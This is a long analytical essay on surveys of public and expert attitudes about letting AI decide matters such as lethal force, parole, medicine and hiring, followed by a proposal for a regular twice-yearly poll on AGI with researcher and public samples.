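A "big role" could mean that AI advises on every case or that it decides some cases alone. Still, people's objections don't follow the stakes. Three times as many respondents ruled out AI for matchmaking as for identifying suspects, even though naming the wrong suspect can ruin someone's life and a bad match usually does little harm. Respondents accepted AI for searching through large amounts of data and rejected it for matters they consider personal.

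Some polls don't cover delegation. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two waves of a survey about AI's expected impact in 13 areas, from utility bills to children's safety, but includes no question about what AI should be allowed to decide in any of them.

### Lethal force

The Quinnipiac University Poll of 19 to 23 March 2026 surveyed 1,397 adults by telephone, with a margin of error of 3.3 points. They opposed "the military using AI to select military targets" by 51% to 36%. Republicans supported it by 56% to 27%, while Democrats opposed it by 72% to 20%. Generation Z opposed it by 69% to 24%, but people born before 1946 supported it by 47% to 32%.

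The party gap disappears when people are asked who should make the final decision. A month earlier, Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026) found that 79% of adults, including 81% of both Democrats and Republicans, said the final decision to use lethal force should always be a human's. The online poll surveyed 1,976 people on 25 February for the think tank ITIF. The two results are compatible if many Republicans imagine software that proposes targets and an officer who approves each strike. Quinnipiac's wording fits that reading and a drone that chooses targets and fires by itself equally well.

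In the Morning Consult poll, 81% of Republicans wanted a human decision before every use of force, but 35% supported developing and deploying "AI-controlled weapons". At least 16% must therefore have given both answers, which are hard to reconcile. They may have pictured weapons that fire only on a human order, or simply agreed with two statements that sounded sensible. Among all adults, 21% favoured deployment, 49% wanted research without deployment and 13% opposed even research.

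The poll also found that 75% thought AI "not yet reliable enough" for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight. This answer concerns current reliability, so it doesn't show how many would object to a reliable system. The poll took place during a dispute between Anthropic and the US military over limits on the use of AI, and 56% of respondents had heard little or nothing about the dispute.

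### Suspects, juries and parole

The questions closest to criminal sentencing are about identifying suspects and choosing jurors, which come before it, and parole, which comes after. In the Pew survey, 61% accepted at least a small role for AI in identifying suspects, compared with 33% for choosing jurors. Perhaps people think AI is only advising when it identifies a suspect, because detectives and a court will check the lead. In the Rutgers survey, only 26% would let AI assist with parole, even though the question said that a person would make the final decision.

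AI experts are not very hopeful about AI's effect on criminal justice either. According to Stanford HAI, 32% of the experts in Pew's 2024 study expected it to be positive, compared with 19% of the public.

### Medicine

Quinnipiac asked people what they would want if an AI tool were proven to read medical scans more accurately than a human. Only 3% would rely on the AI alone, 14% would rely on a human alone, and 81% wanted both.

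Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, sees this as a sign of distrust in AI. That may be true of the 14% who preferred the less accurate reader. But respondents weren't told that AI alone was more accurate than AI and a doctor together. Two readers can catch each other's mistakes, so somebody who fully trusts the AI might still want both. Respondents also weren't told whose opinion should count when the AI and the doctor disagree, which is when the level of delegation matters.

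*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports interviews about using AI to decide who should receive a donated kidney. Many interviewees knew that human judgment is flawed and hoped AI could correct for this, but they still wanted a human expert to have the final say. The paper attributes this view to "most participants", though it cites only six of at least 20. Some interviewees welcomed a machine's objectivity, while others feared it would lack empathy.

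Patients may not get to choose whether AI is used in their own healthcare. Pew Research Center's *Many Americans don't think they have a say whether AI is used* (2026), based on a survey in June, found that many Americans would like more say in that decision.

### Hiring and supervision

Quinnipiac asked whether people would take a job in which an AI program was their direct boss, assigning their tasks and setting their hours. Among Americans, 80% said they would be unwilling and 15% said they would be willing. Opposition was similar among white-collar (88%) and blue-collar workers (81%). The question doesn't mention whether an employee could appeal to a person. It also doesn't include any benefit in return, such as higher pay, so it measures distaste for an AI boss better than it predicts how many people would turn down the job.

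Many people would be satisfied with being told when AI is used. In the Rutgers survey, 76% wanted employers to disclose when AI evaluates workers or applicants, and fewer than 6% disagreed.

### Government and law-making

Spain's IE University reported in 2021 that 51% of Europeans would like to give parliamentary seats to algorithms. The headline of its announcement, *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots*, goes further than the survey question. Pérez-Ortiz's *Will AI replace policymakers?* paraphrases the question as being about reducing the number of MPs and giving those seats to an algorithm with access to people's data "to maximise your interests".

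That proposal would keep some human MPs, who could presumably outvote the algorithm. It also promised a benefit that no politician can guarantee and mentioned no drawback except, perhaps, the use of personal data. People who agreed might have cared more about having fewer politicians than about having a machine govern.

Opinion also varied widely between countries. Protothema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows* (2021) reports that 69% opposed the idea in the UK, 56% in the Netherlands and 54% in Germany. Support in the UK was 31%, which leaves nobody undecided. The survey had 2,769 respondents in 11 countries, or about 250 in each, which gives a margin of error of roughly six points per country. Germany's 54% is therefore compatible with an even split.

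Two years earlier, IE University had asked a blunter question in eight European countries. *One in four Europeans favor artificial intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* (2019) found that only one in four people preferred AI to make important decisions about running their country. Support for government by AI is unlikely to have doubled in two years. The 2019 figure is close to the 27% of Americans who accepted any role for AI in governing in Pew's 2025 survey, although that role could have been only advisory.

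Europeans were more open to AI in administration than the 2019 result might suggest. In the 2021 survey, a third would rather have an algorithm than a civil servant decide their welfare payments or work visa. People who have waited months for an official's decision may not see human judgment as safer.

### Care and relationships

Pew's respondents objected most strongly to AI in faith and love, and were divided on mental health support. But in Quinnipiac's poll, 15% had already asked AI for personal advice and 5% had used it for companionship (8% of Generation Z). YouGov (2026) found in June that one in five adults under 30 had had an ongoing personal friendship with a chatbot. The two figures for young people aren't directly comparable, because "friendship" and "companionship" may mean different things to people and YouGov used an opt-in online panel.

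LEAP's experts expect AI companions to become much more common. According to Stanford HAI, they forecast that 10% of American adults would use one daily by 2027 and 30% by 2040, while the public forecast 20% by 2040. If the experts are right, many Americans will form relationships with AI, even though most thought it should play no part in judging human relationships. A person can hold both views, since enjoying conversations with a chatbot doesn't mean wanting it to choose their spouse.

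### Why do people object?

For *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), the psychologists Bigman and Gray ran a series of experiments with Americans and Canadians recruited on Mechanical Turk. Each participant read about either a person or a machine making a decision, then rated from 1 to 5 how acceptable it was for that person or machine to make it.

| Decision | Average rating, human | Average rating, machine |
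|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Drone strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| The same surgery, which succeeds | 3.43 | 2.71 |

People rated the machine higher when the surgery succeeded, but still slightly below the doctor whose patient had died.

Bigman and Gray think people object partly because machines seem to lack a full mind. Participants rated the parole computer at 2.73 for the ability to think and plan, compared with 3.88 for a human committee. For the ability to feel, the computer got 1.20 and the committee 3.70. People who saw less mind in the decision-maker tended to find its decisions less acceptable.

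That is a correlation, and the parole scenario may have strengthened it by mentioning prisoners' remorse and victims' emotional testimony. A better test is to make the machine seem more capable of feeling and see whether people accept it more. Bigman and Gray tried this with a medical computer that spoke in an expressive voice and said it had emotions. Its rating was 2.43, compared with 2.29 for a flat-voiced version, a difference that could be due to chance. But the voice didn't convince many listeners, who rated the computer's ability to feel at 1.95 out of 5.

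Having the computer only advise the doctor worked much better. When 100 people chose who should decide on the child's surgery, 64 chose the doctor with the computer's advice, 32 chose the doctor alone and four chose the computer.

### Would better performance be enough?

The results of Bigman and Gray's last experiment depended on how they asked the question. Among participants who chose directly between the doctor and the computer, 7% chose the computer when both had a 75% success rate, and 72% chose it when its success rate was 95%.

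Other participants saw only one decider, with a success rate of either 75% or 95%, and rated it as in the earlier experiments. They also learned that doctors average 75%. The higher rate made no detectable difference, and the computer still scored lower than the doctor. Since the higher rate didn't help the doctor either, ratings of a single decider may simply be insensitive to success rates, so this result isn't strong evidence that better performance can't remove the objection to computers. People probably find it easier to weigh 95% when they also see a 75% alternative.

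Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School tested the question on a much larger scale, collecting 23,570 ratings of 940 occupations. According to the abstract in Market Design's *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), they wanted to separate objections based on performance, which should fade as AI improves, from objections of principle, which shouldn't. Poznań University of Economics and Business' *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?* reports that the 2,357 respondents accepted automation for about 30% of occupations with present AI, and for 58% if AI were better and cheaper than a human. Support for AI as a tool that helps human workers was 94% to 96%.

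People didn't want to automate 70% of occupations now, but they found automating two-fifths of those (28 of the 70 percentage points) acceptable if AI were better and cheaper. Berkman Klein Center's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026) concludes that resistance comes from doubts about feasibility, not from ethical objections about devaluing human labour. That explanation fits these two-fifths, but not necessarily the remaining occupations. Some respondents may have objected to automating those on principle, while others may have doubted that the imagined AI was possible or worried about the workers' income.

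Committed opponents may be harder to persuade. A study quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) found that a majority of Americans who opposed AI said their views wouldn't change even if it proved safe and beneficial. But people aren't always good at predicting what would change their minds. If Bigman and Gray had asked their participants in advance, many might have said they would never choose the computer.

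People can come to see AI as more competent without becoming more confident that it will serve them. Gallup found that the share of Americans who thought AI was worse than people fell slightly between 2023 and 2026, by seven percentage points for driving, six for financial advice and five for medical advice. Over part of that period, Rutgers found that confidence in AI to act in the public interest stayed at 46%.

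### What workers want to hand over

People may know more about their own work than about parole or drone strikes. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao and colleagues (2025) asked American workers, task by task, whether they wanted AI to take over and how much human involvement they wanted to keep. They then compared the answers with AI experts' ratings of what the technology could do. Unlike a general poll, this comparison separates tasks that workers want to keep even though AI could do them from tasks they want to give away but AI can't do yet.

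Among workers who resisted automation, 45% mentioned a lack of trust in AI's accuracy, capability or reliability. The next most common reasons were fear of losing their job (23%) and AI's lack of human qualities (16.3%). Better AI could remove the lack of trust, but it would make the fear of job loss worse.

Shao and colleagues also compared workers' wishes with usage records from Anthropic's chatbot Claude for December 2024 and January 2025. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of use. The researchers call this a mismatch, but it doesn't show that people were using AI against their wishes. Those occupations may be small, their workers may not have had access to Claude, and a chatbot of that time could not do many of the tasks those workers wanted to automate.

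### What people do

People's stated objections poorly predict whether they will take a machine's advice. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants judged 18 moral dilemmas. The AI's recommendation alone had relatively little influence on them, but when the AI gave reasons, it swayed them about as much as social pressure from other people. The researchers suggest that participants incorporated the AI's arguments into their own reasoning, and say the result needs to be replicated with larger and more varied samples.

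Surveys show a similar gap between trust and use. Only 21% of Americans told Quinnipiac they could trust AI's information most or almost all of the time, but 51% had used it for research and 20% for medical advice. In April, 23% told YouGov they trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make ethical decisions. In July, YouGov reported that 11% trusted it to make such decisions and 73% did not. The difference may reflect July's simpler answer options more than a fall in trust, because people with mild confidence could choose "a fair amount" in April.

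Someone who doesn't trust AI can still reasonably use it for advice, for example by asking a chatbot about a rash before seeing a doctor. The same goes for money. In YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses poll results*, 40% thought public AI tools should be allowed to offer financial advice and 35% thought they shouldn't. But CBS News' *Poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* (2026) found that most Americans were uncomfortable with AI handling their finances.

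In the Rutgers survey, 31% of employed adults said their job required them to use AI. Stanford HAI reports that across 47 countries, 58% of employees used AI at work at least semi-regularly, while 53% trusted it for work. Trust was lower in most of Europe and North America, at 40% to 48%.

The accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) surveyed more than 18,000 people in several countries and found that 16% had already used AI that acts on their behalf without human intervention. Of those surveyed, 36% would trust AI to apply discounts automatically, and 34% would trust it to deal with customer service. These are small decisions that a customer can usually undo. EY advises companies on adopting AI, so it has an interest in showing that customers are ready for it.

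### What should an AGI be allowed to decide?

None of these surveys asks which responsibilities people don't want machines to have. Most don't specify how capable the AI is, and neither does AP-NORC's question about keeping AI under human control. The polls that describe superintelligence ask whether companies should build it or governments should ban it.

The nearest substitutes are two questions that remove doubt about the AI's performance. Quinnipiac asked about a scan reader proven to be more accurate, and Friis and Riley asked about AI that is better and cheaper than a human worker. Hardly anyone would rely on the scan reader alone, but Friis and Riley found that people would accept automation in almost twice as many occupations once AI was described this way. The answer options explain much of the difference, since Quinnipiac let people keep the doctor without giving anything up, while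 Friis and Riley asked about automation and assistance separately.

Neither question describes a system that is better than people at nearly everything. Human approval might mean less with such a system, because the person approving a decision may be unable to tell whether it is a good one. The 79% who want a human to make the final decision on lethal force presumably have in mind someone who understands the choice. Nobody has asked them what they would want if that person had to accept or reject the machine's recommendation without being able to judge it.

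## Why is there no regular, widely trusted poll on AGI?

In 2024, 56% of the AI experts in Pew Research Center's survey expected AI to have a positive effect over the next 20 years. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), 33% of AI practitioners had a favourable view of AI's long-term impact. Among the public, the figure was 10%, compared with 17% in Pew's survey.

Other surveys suggest that opinion didn't collapse in between. In spring 2026, 57.5% of LEAP's experts expected a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, almost exactly Pew's figure. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked American adults twice in 2026 about the next ten years, and found 17% and then 18% positive. Most of the apparent fall therefore probably comes from different samples and wording, though that conclusion is shaky because 42% of LEAP's public panel were positive. A poll that asked comparable samples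 the same questions every year would make such puzzles much rarer.

### Eight surveys that come back

Some reputable organisations poll regularly on AI. At least eight surveys have repeated some of their questions. They include the UK government's tracker of attitudes to data and AI, and AIMS, a survey by the Sentience Institute, a nonprofit that studies the moral standing of AI and other minds.

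| Survey | Who answers | How often | What it repeats | Does it ask about AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI | Authors at leading AI venues | 2016, 2022, 2023, 2024 | Nearly everything | Yes, as HLMI and FAOL |
| LEAP | Chosen experts, superforecasters, a public panel | Ten waves, June 2025 to July 2026 | AI's impact by 2040 | Yes, in Wave 8 |
| Annenberg | US adults, probability panel | Twice in 2026 | Five questions | No |
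| Quinnipiac | US adults | April 2025, March and September 2026 | Eleven AI questions, one of them since 2023 | Not by name |
| Pew | US adults, probability panel; AI experts in 2024 | About yearly | Concern and excitement | Not regularly |
| Gallup | US adults | About yearly since 2023 | Harm and good, trust | Not regularly |
| UK tracker | UK adults | About yearly since 2021 | Trust, benefits and risks | Not regularly |
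| AIMS | US adults, opt-in panels | 2021, 2023, 2024 | Moral concern for AI, policy | Yes, since 2023 |

They also differ in how much an outsider can check, and how soon.

| Survey | Data | Who pays | Wait for results |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI | Answers and code for 2023 | Donors, some tied to effective altruism | 3 months for 2023, over a year for 2024 |
| LEAP | Combined forecasts | Open Philanthropy and another donor | 3 weeks for Wave 8 |
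| Annenberg | Detailed tables | University research centre | 7 weeks, then 3 |
| Quinnipiac | Detailed tables | University | 1 week in March 2026 |
| Pew | Raw data, usually later | Pew Charitable Trusts | About 5 months for experts |
| Gallup | Summaries, with most raw data by subscription | Gallup and partners | Weeks to months |
| UK tracker | Detailed tables | Government | A few months |
| AIMS | Raw data | Nonprofit's donors | A few months |

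ESPAI has the best sample of researchers and the steadiest wording, but six years passed between its first and second rounds. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) posted the 2023 results as a preprint about three months after fieldwork, while the journal version took two years. Results from the next round, in December 2024, took longer than the preprint even without journal review. AI Impacts still described them as "coming soon" on 31 October 2025, in a long defence of its methods.

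LEAP is quick and frequent, but it samples people policymakers might consult, not the whole field. Murphy and colleagues promise at least three years of surveys. AGI wasn't an early priority either, and LEAP didn't include a question about it until the eighth wave. The technology blogger Wladawsky-Berger describes LEAP as an attempt to replace vague claims about concepts like AGI with specific, testable questions, such as when self-driving cars will provide a fifth of American ride-hailing trips.

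General trackers sample the public well but rarely mention AGI. AIMS includes questions about AGI, but irregularly and without a matching survey of experts. AI Digest's forecasting survey, which Epoch AI helped analyse, ran for 2025 and 2026, but anyone who finds it can take it. Nobody regularly asks broad samples of both researchers and the public the same questions about AGI.

### What a second wave can reveal

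Annenberg's survey shows the value of repeating a poll. The centre interviewed 1,330 adults between 17 February and 20 March 2026, and 1,320 between 16 June and 19 July. The second group included 1,241 people from the first, a retention rate of 93%.

| Answer | Feb–Mar | June–July | Change, full samples (95% interval) | Change, same people (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 48.9% | 60.6% | +11.8 (6.9 to 16.6) | +12.5 (9.0 to 16.1) |
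| Think the government regulates AI too little | 65.4% | 67.9% | +2.5 (−2.1 to 7.2) | +3.4 (−0.3 to 7.1) |
| AI's impact on the US will be negative | 41.9% | 39.5% | −2.4 (−7.2 to 2.4) | −1.4 (−5.1 to 2.3) |

Opposition to data centres had jumped within four months, while expectations of AI's impact had hardly changed. Someone who saw only the July figure might have mistaken the opposition for a long-standing attitude or part of a general turn against AI.

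The last column has narrower intervals because people who answer twice act as their own comparison. If r is the correlation between their two answers, then in a simple random sample:

margin for the same people = margin for fresh samples × √(1 − r)

For data centres, r was 0.55, which should cut the margin by about a third. The actual cut was about a quarter because Annenberg's weighting and grouping of answers complicate the formula.

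The correlations were 0.64 for AI's expected impact and 0.66 for how often people had used AI in the past month. Opinions about AI's future were about as stable as reports of recent behaviour, which is some evidence that people weren't inventing them on the spot. Answers to an AGI question might be less stable, because fewer people have thought about AGI.

Small changes in presentation can still distort a trend. In its May report, the Annenberg Public Policy Center described one item as AI's impact on "relations between the United States and China". Its August report labels the same answers "U.S. competition with China", which sounds like a question about who is winning. The reports also give different spring figures for the share of independents who expected AI to have a negative impact, 52% in the May report and 42% in the August one. The centre had widened that group from 115 people to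 162, partly by adding people who hadn't named a party. A reader who compared the May report's 52% with the summer figure of 46% would see a fall, but the August tables show a rise from 42% to 46%.

### Why nobody has filled the gap

A regular poll needs a lasting definition of AGI, but AI keeps surpassing the obvious ones. Sarma and colleagues note that the best systems often score close to the maximum on leading benchmarks within two years, so a question tied to one would soon be pointless. If the question isn't tied to a benchmark, respondents can each use their own definition, which may change as AI improves.

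Pollsters have to choose between keeping old wording and staying relevant. In April 2025, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked what people used AI for, and its list included writing emails and having conversations. By March 2026 it had dropped both and added medical advice, personal advice and companionship. The new list fits 2026 better, but without a 2025 figure for companionship, readers can't tell whether more people were turning to AI for company than a year before. AI Impacts instead kept its survey consistent, and even retained a mistake from 2016.

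A pollster who changes a question can give half the sample the old version and half the new one for a while, then adjust for the difference. This takes many respondents. With 1,000 in each half, the measured difference has a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points, and cutting that to 2.2 would take four such waves.

Money is a smaller obstacle than it looks for a short survey and a large one for a long survey. AI Impacts says it paid about 2,000 researchers $50 each, or $100,000 in all. LEAP pays its members all year round, including $8 a survey for the public panel. If all its 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answered twelve surveys, the annual bill would be:

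339 × $2,000 + 60 × $1,000 + 1,400 × 12 × $8 = $872,400

Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1,071,000 over two years, or about $536,000 a year. Even if some participants are absent, payments on this scale would leave little of the grant for staff, which helps explain why LEAP has a second donor and runs for a limited time.

LEAP also takes up a lot of its members' time. The median expert spends 44 minutes on each survey, which would add up to almost nine hours a year. The number of experts who completed a survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, then by 4% between the second and third. The early dropouts may just be people who signed up without much thought. But if busy sceptics leave and enthusiasts stay, the panel's average will shift even if nobody changes their mind.

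Distrust of sponsors is harder to fix with money. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) reports a survey that asked 250 people to imagine an important discovery in their field that would take ten years without AI. Nearly all expected AI to bring it forward. This may reflect their hopes accurately, but few critics of OpenAI will trust a survey from the company. Open Philanthropy, meanwhile, made its LEAP grant under its programme on risks from advanced AI, and Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* promotes the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues as a "clear corrective to the media hype" about extinction. None of this proves that anyone distorted the results, but it gives each camp a reason to dismiss the others' findings.

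### Three polls that work

Economists have had a regular forecasting poll since 1968. The Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia has run since 1990, asks a few dozen forecasters every quarter about growth, inflation and unemployment. It publishes each person's forecasts under a number instead of a name, so anyone can score one forecaster's results over many years. Its members already forecast for a living, and official statistics soon show who was right. The main reason nobody can simply copy this model for AGI is that no official statistic exists to check the forecasts against.

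The Clark Center at the University of Chicago covers opinion as well as forecasts. Its panel of prominent economists agree or disagree with short statements on policy and rate their confidence, and the center publishes their answers by name. Ecosyste.ms' *econpanel* describes a free software package that collects and organizes the answers from the website, so outsiders can do their own analysis. Publishing names discourages careless answers, but in a poll on AI it would also discourage honest ones, since an employee of an AI company could hardly say in public that her employer's product has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

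Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists that monitors American democracy, is the closest model for an AGI poll because it surveys both experts and the public. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists its experts' probabilities alongside those from the forecasting site Metaculus and three AI systems. It dates each forecast and continues to display questions after they are settled or cancelled, so wrong forecasts remain visible. It also reports the experts' forecasts both as given and corrected for pessimism. AI researchers' forecasts might one day need a correction toward faster progress, but a few years of results from related questions are not enough to determine its size.

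### A design that could start next year

A workable poll could run every March and September, with about 15 minutes of questions and two main samples.

**Researchers.** The organisers would keep a list of people who have recently published at the main AI venues, including the ethics conferences that ESPAI leaves out. ESPAI's list had about 20,000 names and a 15% response rate. At that rate, getting 1,000 new people per wave would mean inviting about 6,700 each time, or two-thirds of the list each year with two waves. It would be better to ask everyone to answer twice, six months apart. Each wave would then have about 500 new and 500 returning members, and a typical researcher would be invited once in three years. At $50 an answer, payments would total $100,000 a year. AI Impacts suggests paying some people much more than $50 to see whether those who are harder to persuade to take part have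 different views, and the poll should do this in its first wave.

For the public sample, about 2,000 adults from a probability panel would answer the same core questions, again with half returning. One country is enough to begin with. Smaller groups of AI company staff and superforecasters could answer too, provided the poll always reports their answers separately.

The core questions would stay the same for ten years.

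| Core question | Answers |
|---|---|
| How likely is it that, by the end of 2030, 2035 and 2050, AI will do at least 90% of the tasks in every computer-based job as well as a typical professional, at no greater cost? | A probability for each date; a random half name years instead |
| The same, for every job, including physical ones | As above |
| If the first kind of AI exists, how good or bad will it be for humanity? | Five outcomes sharing 100% |
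| What should happen to development of the most capable AI? | Faster, as now, slower, stop until proven safe, stop for good, don't know |
| What should such an AI be allowed to do in parole decisions? | Nothing, advise, decide with approval, decide unless overruled, decide alone, don't know |
| How much had you thought about this before today? | Five levels |

The poll should name calendar dates because "the next ten years" covers a different period each time the question is asked. A researcher who is sure that AGI will arrive between 2030 and 2050, and thinks every year equally likely, would answer 35% in 2027 and 50% in 2030 without having learned anything new. If the question were whether AGI will arrive by 2040, she would answer 50% both times.

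The remaining third of the questionnaire would rotate. Some of these questions should have answers within two years, so that the poll builds up a record. Others could be conditional, such as how a limit on the largest training runs would change the forecast. Sarma and colleagues think conditional forecasts are more useful to governments than dates alone. Each rotating question needs a fixed date when it will be asked again. Annenberg asked about seven possible effects of AI in its spring wave and six others in its summer wave, so its survey can't yet show a trend in any of them.

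The organisers should publish results within 30 days, as LEAP and Annenberg have done, and the anonymous answers within 90. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments would be too slow if transformative AI came in the late 2020s. Surveys twice a year may also be too slow, so the organisers should be able to send three core questions to a random part of the sample after an event listed in advance, such as a company announcing that AI does most of its research.

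A university or a public statistics office should own the poll, and no donor should supply more than a fifth of the money. AI companies and campaign groups should be able to propose questions but not vote on them. The board that votes on questions should include at least one researcher who thinks extinction risk is overblown and one who thinks it is urgent, and both should approve the wording before anyone sees an answer. The board would publish every question asked, with a dated list of corrections.

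The board also needs time. *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes how the organisers of AI100, a project meant to last a hundred years, expected to have several years to choose its first topic and recruit a study panel. The timetable shrank, and the panel's 17 members came from fewer countries and disciplines than the organisers had wanted, which some readers of the panel's report noticed. The organisers of a long-term poll should spend the first year testing questions. AI Impacts already does some of this testing by asking people to think aloud while they take its survey.

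### Would it only lend false precision?

A critic could accept every detail of this design and still object that publishing guesses about AGI twice a year, with margins of error, would make them look like measurements. Researchers' dates for AGI differ by 69 years depending on whether the question mentions tasks or jobs, and almost everyone Todd scored had expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. The margins of error would cover only random sampling error, which is the smallest of these problems.

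Publishing a poll regularly also produces reports of changes that never happened. If a poll tracks 20 figures and opinion stays the same, on average one figure per wave will still show a "significant" change, because the usual threshold gives a false positive one time in 20. Journalists will write about that figure, and respondents who read the coverage may then move towards the published average. Sarma and colleagues also point out that forecasts can affect what they predict, for example by attracting investment.

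Careful organisers can't fully control how others report their results. Good Judgment complained that a short post about LEAP's fifth wave lost the nuance of the full report. Wladawsky-Berger's summary of LEAP gives the corrected version of the 23% result on rapid progress, but also includes the mistaken one later on the same page.

These are good reasons to doubt a headline date, but much weaker reasons to doubt the rest of the poll. People know best whether they want AGI, even though they may be poor judges of when it will come. A regular poll such as ESPAI can also measure change even when its dates are biased, because a constant bias cancels out between waves. This works less well if people's idea of AI shifts between waves, so the poll needs a definition that doesn't depend on the latest product.

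Without a regular poll, governments and investors would still rely on company leaders' predictions and on surveys that are two or three years old. A poll could avoid adding to the problem by never publishing a single year for AGI. It could instead report how many researchers think AGI has less than a 10% chance of arriving by 2035, how many think the chance is more than 50%, and how many had hardly thought about the question before being invited.
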